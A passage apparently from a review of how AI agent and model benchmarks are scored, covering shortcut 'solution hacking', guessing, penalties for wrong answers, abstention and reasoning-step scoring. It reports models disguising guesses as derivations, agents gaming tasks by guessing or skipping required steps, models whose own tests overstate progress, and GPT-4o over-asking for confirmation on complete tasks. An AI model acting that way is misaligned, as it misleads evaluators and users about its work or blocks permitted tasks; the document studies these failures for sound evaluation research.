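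String matching can't explain most of these results. Only six of the 36 combinations involve AssistantBench or GAIA, which compare short answers with gold answers. Another six involve CORE-Bench, where agents report values from a scientific analysis they have reproduced. Even if none of those twelve improved with more effort, the other nine of the 21 that didn't improve would come from benchmarks that run the agent's code, check a database or judge its actions on websites.

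The count also doesn't show that reasoning does harm. If extra effort made no difference, chance would produce about as many rises as falls, and accuracy rose in 15 combinations. Some of the benchmarks are also small. AssistantBench has 33 public tasks, so one more success raises the score by 3 points.

A pass-or-fail score can also hide progress. *MetaAct* (2026) compared two agents, ReAct and ReflAct, on 60 tasks in a simulated science environment. ReflAct keeps relating its current state to its goal. Each agent completed 3 tasks, but ReflAct took 27% fewer steps and scored higher on a scale with partial credit, 31.9 to ReAct's 27.5. ReflAct reasoned better than ReAct, but not well enough to avoid an irreversible error that both agents kept making.

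Kapoor and colleagues found more encouraging results for careful agents in 1,634 transcripts from AssistantBench, CORE-Bench and SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. Agents that explicitly verified a result, for instance by writing a test or comparing search results, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Those that fixed a failed tool call or a missed instruction during the run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed.

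These correlations probably exaggerate the benefit, because the agents with something to verify are the ones already close to a solution. The figure for self-correction counts only repairs that worked, so it partly measures how fixable the problem was.

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build agents for business tasks, with or without an extra stage in which the model wrote its own tests, scored the agent and revised it. They compared 252 builds across three models and seven tasks and found no detectable effect of this stage on the final score, but the uncertainty is large. For Claude Opus 5 in one of the two set-ups, the estimated effect was a loss of 9.4 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 21 to a gain of 2.

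The model's own tests were part of the problem. In the Claude Opus 4.8 builds that the researchers examined in detail, scores on those tests rose by an average of 16.9 points, while scores on the benchmark's hidden tests rose by 3.2. In 6 of 24 revision rounds, the score on the model's own tests rose but the hidden-test score didn't change.

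## Correct answers reached by invalid reasoning

Poor reasoning can get full marks when the final answer happens to be right. For instance, some of ReAct's correct answers on HotpotQA rested on invented facts. The largest study of this problem covers mathematics, physics and chemistry questions that a model answers in one go, without tools. These questions are scored only on the final answer, as are tasks on most agent benchmarks.

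### A salt identified from memory

One chemistry problem asks for the identity of a thallium salt, and the decisive clue is that the metal makes up 81% of its mass. A mole of thallium weighs 204.4 grams, so the rest of the salt must weigh about 48 grams per mole of thallium. Sulfate fits because a mole of it weighs 96 grams and binds two moles of thallium ions. Carbonate would add 30 grams per mole of thallium, and nitrate would add 62.

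A model skipped this calculation. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that the compound is 81% metal, but never worked out the figures for carbonate (87%) or nitrate (77%). The check had some value, since either of those salts would have failed it, but it didn't show that sulfate was the only salt that fits. Thallium nitrite, for example, is 81.6% metal, so a slightly looser check would have accepted it too.

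Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, define "solution hacking" as a correct solution in which a shortcut replaces an essential step that the problem is meant to test. A solution can follow a different method from the reference solution, as long as it uses the ability being tested and establishes the answer independently.

Testing a candidate answer can therefore be acceptable in one solution and not in another. In a similar problem, a model derived an equation linking the mass of the metal to the mass of the rest of the salt. It then tried iron, checked every condition and used the equation to rule out other metals. Ren and colleagues accept this solution.

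### How often models take shortcuts

To measure shortcuts on a large scale, Ren and colleagues had a panel of three language models read each solution without seeing the gold answer. The panel decided by majority vote whether the solution contained a shortcut. The table shows the share of solutions the panel flagged. The last column includes only the strongest current model from each developer's series.

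| Difficulty | Source of problems | All models | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Textbooks and simple mathematics | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Medium | Olympiads and similar contests | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Hard | Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts | 37.4% | 26.3% |

Part of the rise in the third column comes from the choice of models, because weaker models such as GPT-4.1 attempted only the medium and hard problems. The rise is smaller among the strongest models but still large. These rates also include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition requires a correct answer.

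The share of correct answers that the panel flagged is the more useful figure for benchmark scores. It ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across eleven models on the medium and hard problems. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Accuracy without flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
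| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy of the eleven models but falls to third place without the flagged answers, while Gemini rises from fifth to second. Gemini's low rate of flagged answers may partly reflect the voting rule. The panel consisted of Gemini, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, and none of them judged its own solutions. A panel member's solution was therefore flagged only if both other members agreed, whereas another model's solution needed votes from any two of the three.

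On about 300 solutions that specialists had labelled, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the legitimate solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, but this follows only if shortcuts are common. With those error rates, the panel would overstate any true rate below about 30%. For example, if 10% of a model's solutions took shortcuts, the panel would flag about 21% of all its solutions. The panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so false alarms must be rarer there, but the figures for the best models on hard problems could be too high or too low.

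Weaker models took shortcuts more often but gained less from them. Only about 7% of GPT-4.1's flagged solutions had the right answer. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures imply that about 43% of flagged solutions and 42% of unflagged solutions were right. Scoring only the final answer would therefore barely distinguish the two groups.

The share of solutions flagged doesn't depend on difficulty alone. The panel flagged 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam but only 16% on PHYBench, a very hard physics benchmark. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names of compounds are easier to guess and check than the formulas that many physics problems ask for.

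### Prompts that forbid shortcuts

If models could derive the answers they had guessed, forbidding guesses should produce more valid solutions. Ren and colleagues tested this with four prompts on the three panel models, using medium and hard problems. Each prompt let the model decline if it couldn't find a rigorous solution.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Correct and not flagged | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
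| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0.0% |
| Forbids each type of shortcut | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Requires proof that no other answer is possible | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Explains the marking rule and allows exhaustive search where appropriate | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Requires the model to name its method first and label each step as derived or guessed | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

The share of valid correct solutions barely changed under the first three of these prompts, which suggests that the models mostly couldn't derive what they had guessed. The strictest prompt lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, but 3.4 of those points came from a drop in valid solutions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest drop in valid solutions, from 41.2% to 33.0%. Explaining the marking rule did not reduce valid solutions overall, but it removed only about a third of the flagged correct answers.

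On medium mathematics problems, asking the models for proof raised the share of valid correct solutions from 51.9% to 56.2%. The models had evidently taken shortcuts on some problems even though they were able to do the derivations.

A stricter prompt could also lead a model to disguise a guess as a derivation. Models sometimes do this even when they aren't asked for rigour. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) reports examples on problems from the Putnam competition for university students. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n.

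The answer, n = 1, is correct, and the missing proof takes only a few lines. For any larger n, the numbers a, b and c would all have to be divisible by the same prime. Dividing them by that prime leaves a smaller solution with the same property, and this can't go on forever. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for discounting an unreliable answer than for certifying a good one.

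### Why an audit of AGORA found no shortcuts

An agent's trajectory contains more evidence than a written solution. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this evidence to check for shortcuts on a benchmark of workplace research. The benchmark has 362 questions about eight collections of reports, spreadsheets and other files, with 9,664 documents in total. An agent works at a command line without internet access and submits a single number. One question asks for the difference between two average growth rates for a German renewable technology, one taken from a regulator's tables and the other from ministry reports. The gold answer is −18.03 percentage points.

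Guo and colleagues read all 413 correct trajectories from the two strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They found no case in which the agent had read the answer directly or reached it without the intended reasoning. GPT-5.5 made a median of 12 tool calls and Gemini 34. On one question that only GPT-5.5 solved, it wrote a program to follow the table's headings, dropped incomplete years and calculated growth of 51%. Other models searched for matching text and used the wrong part of the table, or answered 151% because they did not subtract the starting value.

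The benchmark's creators did the audit themselves and don't explain how they decided whether reasoning was as intended. Many tool calls rule out a quick guess, but not a long, faulty calculation that happens to give the right number. Still, missed cases probably don't explain the large contrast with the science problems. Even if the reviewers missed 39% of shortcuts, as the panel of models did, they would probably have found at least one in 413 trajectories unless the true rate was below about 1.2%.

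Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast either, since Gemini and GPT-5.5 got 59.4% and 54.7% on AGORA, not far above their scores on the science problems. The form of the questions probably matters more. The thallium problem supplies a percentage that a model can use to check its guess. On AGORA, a guess is very unlikely to match −18.03, and an agent can only check a growth rate by finding the tables and calculating it.

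Guo and colleagues also made memory less useful by discarding every question that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could answer without the documents. They reworded the rest to remove names that would lead straight to the evidence. Search benchmarks without such filters can still reward recall. In an audit of search agents, *SearchAtlas* (2026) found that a small group of correct answers came from prior knowledge instead of the retrieved evidence.

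Agents on AGORA sometimes fabricated answers or forgot what they had found. These failures contributed to errors on up to 12% of the questions for the five best models and about 40% for the weakest. The wrong answers scored zero, so an audit of correct trajectories would miss them. Such an audit shows that shortcuts rarely succeed on this benchmark, but it doesn't show that agents never try them.

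The two studies also differ in what they count as a shortcut. AGORA tests whether an agent can find evidence and calculate with it, so writing a program to search the files is part of the task. Ren and colleagues may count a program-like search on a mathematics problem as avoiding the task.

Neither study changed these features one at a time. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* comes closer by comparing 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without multiple-choice options. Reasoning models were especially good at using the options, and some scored much higher with them than without them. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably remove the advantage.

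### A scale for exposure to guessing

Developers could look for such weaknesses before publishing a benchmark. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) rates trajectories on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Rating | Meaning for guessing |
|---|---|
| 0 | The task or the range of possible answers makes a correct guess extremely unlikely, as with working code or a decimal number |
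| 1 | A correct guess is possible in principle but not a reasonable prospect |
| 2 | There are so few plausible answers that guessing could produce a meaningful pass rate |
| 3 | The agent clearly guessed or inferred the answer instead of doing the task, and this was enough to get it right |

AGORA's questions would presumably rate 0. A rating of 2 depends only on the task, while a 3 also requires an agent to have exploited it, so the rating can depend on which agent ran the task. In one of the rubric's real examples, an agent was asked which country had the highest value in a plot. It couldn't read the plot but saw that the data covered only two countries, so it guessed Colombia.

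Two language models rated 256 trajectories for guessing, and people checked 79 of them. The better model found 18 of the 19 that people rated 2 or higher, but it also flagged 11 others. The 79 were deliberately chosen to include many flagged trajectories, so 19 out of 79 isn't an estimate of how common guessing is.

The clearest problems were in CORE-Bench, where many questions about the reproduced papers ask for a colour, an axis or a label and have few plausible answers. Some agents correctly reported a p-value as "<0.05" without completing the analysis, because papers often report that value. The rubric gives common p-values as an example of a score of 1, which means that guessing isn't reasonable in practice, so that example seems too lenient.

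One task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, requires a program that outputs a digit from 0 to 9. An agent wrote a program that always returned the same digit, which had a 10% chance of being right, but it failed. Most questions in GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, were rated at least 2 on a scale of exposure to guessing. Random choice among four options would average only 25%, so this rating doesn't show that high GPQA scores come from guessing. Measuring how much guessing affects a score requires a count of successful guesses or a guessing baseline.

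### When an efficient method is legitimate

A user who needs an answer often has no reason to care how the agent found it. One of the main examples in Ren and colleagues arguably shows a good method. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied the primes until the product matched. This check is sufficient because a number has only one prime factorisation, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. Ren and colleagues object that it only shows that the candidates have the given product, but they accept candidate testing under their own criteria if the check is conclusive and the method is an accepted one.

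The prompt for the main experiment asked for step-by-step reasoning but didn't say that a search would count as invalid. Excluding such searches would not change the results much, because the panel classified only about 11% of the flagged solutions across the three subjects as numerical search or enumeration. Guessed formulas and answers were far more common, and these usually leave the answer unsupported. In one case, a model stated a formula for the longest tour of 1,038 points on a circle but checked it only for 4, 6 and 8 points, so someone without the gold answer would have had no good reason to trust it.

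An agent can use a sound method that doesn't test the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task to find the shortest sorting network for 16 inputs, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any 16 values in order. The agent reproduced a publicly known network with 60 comparisons and got full marks. Reusing a known network is the best choice for an engineer who needs one, but it doesn't show whether the agent can search for new ones.

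In one CORE-Bench task, an agent had to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. It read the labels in the plotting code and never ran the scripts. The benchmark is supposed to test whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results, but the agent's correct answer didn't show this, because the labels would be the same even if the code didn't work.

A question's purpose can also make memory a legitimate method. When Ren and colleagues tried an early version of their audit on questions that test knowledge, it flagged 75.5% of the solutions, although the questions required recalling the answer. They advise against using the audit on such subjects. For mathematical proofs, by contrast, the benchmark in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) separately checks for conclusions drawn from a few examples and for rounded numbers used in place of exact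 ones, because neither can establish an inequality for all positive numbers.

How an agent reaches an answer matters most when its benchmark score is supposed to predict success on new problems. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a position paper, describes coding agents that tried to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 runs with the main model, and 4 of 8 with two other models, the agent used incorrect reasoning to get results that looked right, and the reasoning failed when conditions changed.

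## Scoring rules that penalise wrong answers

Deducting points for wrong answers, as some university entrance exams do, discourages guessing and is faster than checking the reasoning behind every answer. Any benchmark with gold answers can adopt such a rule, but someone has to decide how many points to deduct, and a large deduction can make leaving questions unanswered the best strategy.

### Why guessing never loses

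*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, makes the best-known case for penalties. It starts from the usual scoring, where a right answer gets 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" get 0. Under this scoring, as the arithmetic of null answers showed, any answer that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining, unless the gold answer may itself be null. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and an agent whose search has failed to settle a question also gains by guessing.

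Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers select models and training methods by these scores, and therefore keep the ones that guess. This causal claim is harder to establish than the arithmetic, which is beyond dispute.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Nine score each answer, or each part of it, as right or wrong and give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM judge to rate replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer may beat an honest "I don't know". Only one of the ten, the programming benchmark SWE-bench, is mainly a test of agents, but AssistantBench, an agent benchmark outside the ten, also gives zero for both a blank and a wrong answer.

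One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), points out that this doesn't measure guessing. A model that answers every question wrongly, each time with a stated confidence of 0%, has a perfect calibration score.

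Right-or-wrong scoring can change which of two models looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

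In a later run by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the questions and had an accuracy of 16.0%, compared with 20.6% for o4-mini. They then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini answered 98.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Assuming its original answers stayed equally accurate, only about 9% of the additional answers were correct, compared with 43% of the original ones. GPT-5-mini had therefore mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, but abstaining lowered its accuracy by almost six points.

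### A stated confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1−t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is then

p − (1−p) · t/(1−t) = (p − t) / (1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but the 2026 version has the correct figure.)

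Giving t points for abstaining and zero for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. The rescaling used above for the adjusted τ-bench scores converts one score into the other, with a model that always abstains as the baseline.

A small penalty is sometimes enough to discourage guessing. On WebArena, an agent that found nothing could raise its expected score by answering "N/A", although this was right only about 16% of the time. With a 0.2-point penalty for wrong answers, that guess would lose points on average, provided the agent could instead report that it had failed to find the answer.

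Under this rule with t = 0.75, a model that answers everything and is right 70% of the time scores 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20, less than a model that never answers. If it is 70% sure of every answer, it has ignored the instruction. If it is instead 95% sure on half the questions and 45% sure on the rest, it could score 0.40 by answering only the half it is sure of.

| Strategy at t = 0.75 | Answer rate | Precision on attempted tasks | Score |
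|---|---|---|---|
| Never answers | 0% | none | 0 |
| Answers everything, 70% right | 100% | 70% | −0.20 |
| Answers everything, 75% right | 100% | 75% | 0 |
| Answers only the half it is 95% sure of | 50% | 95% | 0.40 |

Two of these strategies score 0, although one gives no answers and the other gives a right answer three times out of four. A benchmark that penalises wrong answers therefore needs to report the answer rate next to the score.

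### What models do when they know the penalty

In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether penalties for wrong answers would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard against errors. With this safeguard, a model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table shows average scores without and with the safeguard. In the last column, each question included the rule that abstaining earned half the credit of a right answer, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer.

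| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the check raised every model's score, even when the models didn't know about the penalty. The penalty alone was therefore enough to reverse the developer's incentive. Telling the models about the penalty also helped, because they then abstained more sensibly even without the check. Grok 4's score without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as it gained from the check when it wasn't told about the penalty.

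Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helps when the question states that errors carry no penalty. In that case, though, the model used a different prompt to pick the better of its two answers and never abstained, so this result measures the benefit of having two attempts.

Without the check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the questions stated the rule, so a model that always abstained would have scored higher. When no rule was stated, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% right, close to the 70% example above, and about 28% wrong. That gives a score of −0.13 with a penalty of 3. Stating the rule evidently didn't make it cautious enough. The experiment covers only short factual questions, so it doesn't show how agents would respond to a stated penalty in a long task.

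### F-scores and the Omniscience index

SimpleQA, published in 2024, offers an F-score as an alternative to accuracy. This score is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and precision on the questions attempted. If a model attempts n of N questions and gets c right, its F-score is 2c / (N + n). As with set F1, adding a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. Since the F-score can't exceed 1, a guess with a better than even chance always raises the expected score, and a model with a low F-score gains even from guesses that are much less likely to be right.

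The table applies three rules to the 2026 SimpleQA results for the two small models, in the run that didn't state a scoring rule. All figures are percentages or points out of 100.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | F-score | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 23.4 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.9 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
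| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules rank GPT-5-mini above o4-mini, but they differ on the model that never answers, which ranks last by F-score and first under either penalty. The F-score therefore doesn't reward never answering, but under it GPT-5-mini would still gain from any guess with more than about a 12% chance of being right.

SimpleQA's creators also suggested averaging scores with a penalty for errors, according to Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*. Their own benchmark, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, adopts this idea with a penalty of 1. It has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models answer them without tools. The Omniscience index is

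100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions,

with partly correct answers and abstentions both counting as zero. The prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, asks the model to admit when it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. It doesn't state the penalty, so a model has no way to know that the break-even point is 50%.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. A model that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that no real model came close to doing so, since every model answered at least 42% of the questions and all but one answered at least 65%.

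Newer models do far better. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. A model that declined to answer every question would therefore no longer rank near the top. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. This rate is about two thirds for Fable 5.1 and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

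The hallucination rate can't replace the index, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. The rate also doesn't measure how many questions the model can answer.

### Penalties as training rewards

Developers face the same choice of scoring rule when they train a model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If training rewards only correct answers, it should teach a model to guess. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this from Tülu 3, an open model with published versions from successive stages of training. The stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made the model less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions. The result comes from a single series of small models, but it fits the causal claim of Kalai and colleagues.

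AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and others lack necessary information. For example, one question asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made mathematics problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Abstaining can include giving a partial answer or stating a caveat.

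Reasoning models did worse on this measure. Two models with extra training in reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The reasoning models often filled in the missing information. In some cases, they expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answer. A larger reasoning budget raised accuracy on reasoning tasks but generally made abstention worse. Making models bigger had almost no effect on abstention, while a carefully written system prompt helped.

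A small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. That error rate is large relative to a 24% drop, but it would explain the drop only if the judge missed more abstentions by reasoning models, which may happen if they bury caveats in long replies. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Xu and colleagues found contrary evidence when they removed the diagrams from questions. The reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL declined to answer, while the other versions guessed.

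Developers can instead build abstention into the reward. *TruthRL* (2025) trains with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above 50%, the same threshold as on the Omniscience index. This could hold back learning, because a model that is likely to get a kind of question wrong does best by abstaining, and if it stops answering those questions it may never get better at them.

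*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) avoids a fixed threshold. The model gives a confidence q with its answer, and the reward is

y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states q = p, and it then equals p². A model therefore does best by choosing its likeliest answer and being honest about its doubts. A model that is always wrong and says so gets zero, whereas a pure calibration score would rate it as perfect. The user can then decide how much confidence is enough.

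### Agents that stop to ask

An unsure agent can often do something more useful than abstain, such as ask the user or check a record. *Designing for Doubt*, by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, explains why doing so tends to lower the agent's score. AgentBench, a set of tasks in eight environments, scores database tasks by comparing the final tables with a reference, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that looks it up. On WebArena, extra checks use up steps, and an agent that reaches the step limit may get no points.

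The paper tests agents on 144 simulated tasks in personnel administration and server management. In 120 of them, something essential is missing: a required detail, a way to confirm the current state of the system, or the user's approval. For example, a user asks the agent to give Sarah a bonus without saying which Sarah, how much or why. The agent should pause and name what is missing. In the other 24 tasks, the user has supplied everything the agent needs, and it should go ahead.

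Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models in three set-ups. One had no policy on pausing, one had a policy in the prompt, and one had a program that checked each tool call before it ran and could block it. For each of four models, the table gives the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent paused or was stopped, and the share of complete tasks it carried out.

| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Check before each tool call |
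|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-4o carried out only one of the 24 complete tasks, compared with 19 without it, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. A combined score over all 144 tasks would still rise from 58% to 70%, since five sixths of them called for a pause. An agent that refused every task would score 83%, which is the constant-null baseline again. Reporting separate rates for complete tasks and tasks that call for a pause makes this failure visible.

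The program did much better, but it relied on someone to specify in advance which details each tool needs and which actions require approval, and on a separate GPT-4o model to judge whether the user had given that approval. Specifying this in advance is practical for a few payroll tools, but an agent on the open web meets situations that nobody has listed. The test was also small, with each complete task worth about 4 percentage points, and its 144 tasks came from 24 originals that a language model had varied.

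The paper's task pairs are easier to reuse because benchmark developers could add similar ones without choosing a penalty. Each pair consists of an incomplete task and the same task with the missing information added, much like the matched refund requests suggested for τ-bench.

### How large the penalty should be

Setting a penalty means judging how harmful mistakes are, which depends on how the model is used. For example, Kalai and colleagues say that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. The size of the penalty can change which model ranks first. The table uses the published scores of two leading models to estimate their results on the Omniscience questions under different penalties, assuming that the penalty would not change their answers.

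| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 leads if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.5, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 35%. Someone brainstorming might reasonably prefer it, but someone checking drug doses should not.

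Kalai and colleagues concede that thresholds may be "somewhat arbitrary or even random", but argue that this matters less if the question states them. A model that can estimate its own confidence can adjust to each threshold, so a single model could be best at all of them. Testing at several thresholds would also show whether a model adjusts. Stating the threshold answers the complaint that the scoring is unfair, but doesn't fully answer the complaint that it is unrealistic. Users rarely state one, as the 2026 paper acknowledges, and a good assistant has to infer from the request how much a mistake would matter.

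Penalties can also rank a cautious model above one that answers more questions correctly. In the 2025 Omniscience results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and Claude 4.5 Haiku 16%. Yet the published rates imply an index of about −10 for GPT-5 and −6 for Haiku, because GPT-5 gave more than twice as many wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues argue that models like Haiku may suit work with tools, since a model that recognises what it doesn't know can look it up. The benchmark doesn't test this, because it allows no tools.

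A model can also score high without being especially cautious. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 40 on the index in June 2026, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed to its accuracy. Its hallucination rate was a middling 55%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. With a penalty of 1, knowing more can evidently make up for a good deal of guessing, but a penalty of 3 would make this much harder.

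These rules also sort every reply into right, wrong or abstained, and a reply such as "probably 784 square feet, but the listings are from the wrong year" doesn't fit neatly into any of them. If the scorer treats it as an answer, the agent gets no credit for the warning and takes the full penalty if the number is wrong. If the scorer treats it as an abstention, an agent can avoid every penalty by attaching a warning to each guess. One solution is to ask for a numerical confidence, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* does, but a single number wouldn't show the user that the year is the problem.

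## Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing, but a lucky guess still gets full marks. To distinguish a lucky guess from a well-supported answer, a benchmark has to score how the agent reached its answer. Some recent benchmarks compare the agent's written steps with reference steps, some check its tool calls against the evidence the task requires, and others have an LLM judge read the run.

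### Matching written steps to reference steps

Given a photo of three Xbox consoles, the model LLaVA-v1.6-7B correctly chose the middle one as the smallest, but wrote that it was larger than the others. A check of the answer alone would give it full marks. Barrios and Jin (2026) use this example in *Beyond Final Answers* to introduce CRYSTAL, a benchmark of 6,372 questions about images that scores the written steps as well as the answer. LLaVA's reasoning scored 0.15 out of 1.

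Each question has a list of reference steps, 11.6 on average. Four language models that knew the right answer wrote candidate steps. A program merged steps with similar meanings, a fifth model checked the result, and a person approved it. To score a new model, the program measures how similar each of its steps is to each reference step, with 1 as the maximum. It then pairs the steps one to one and counts a pair as a match if the similarity is at least 0.35. If the model writes p steps, the reference has g and m of them match, then

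Match F1 = 2m / (p + g).

This is set F1 with reasoning steps as the items. A second score also penalises steps in the wrong order:

Ordered Match F1 = Match F1 × (0.7 + 0.3r),

where r is the share of matched steps that fit into one sequence in the reference order.

To test the matching, a person judged 100 pairs of steps without seeing the program's verdicts and agreed with the program on 84. The person accepted all 47 of the program's rejections but only 37 of its 53 matches, so every error inflated the score. Barrios and Jin chose many borderline pairs, so the error rate is probably lower in normal use. However, 9 of the 16 false matches had a similarity between 0.50 and 0.70, well above the threshold.

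LLaVA's results also suggest that the matching is too lenient. The model answered only 24.66% of the questions correctly, yet 96.1% of its steps matched a reference step. The program probably accepts false statements about the right subject, although LLaVA's reasoning may have been sound until the last step in most cases.

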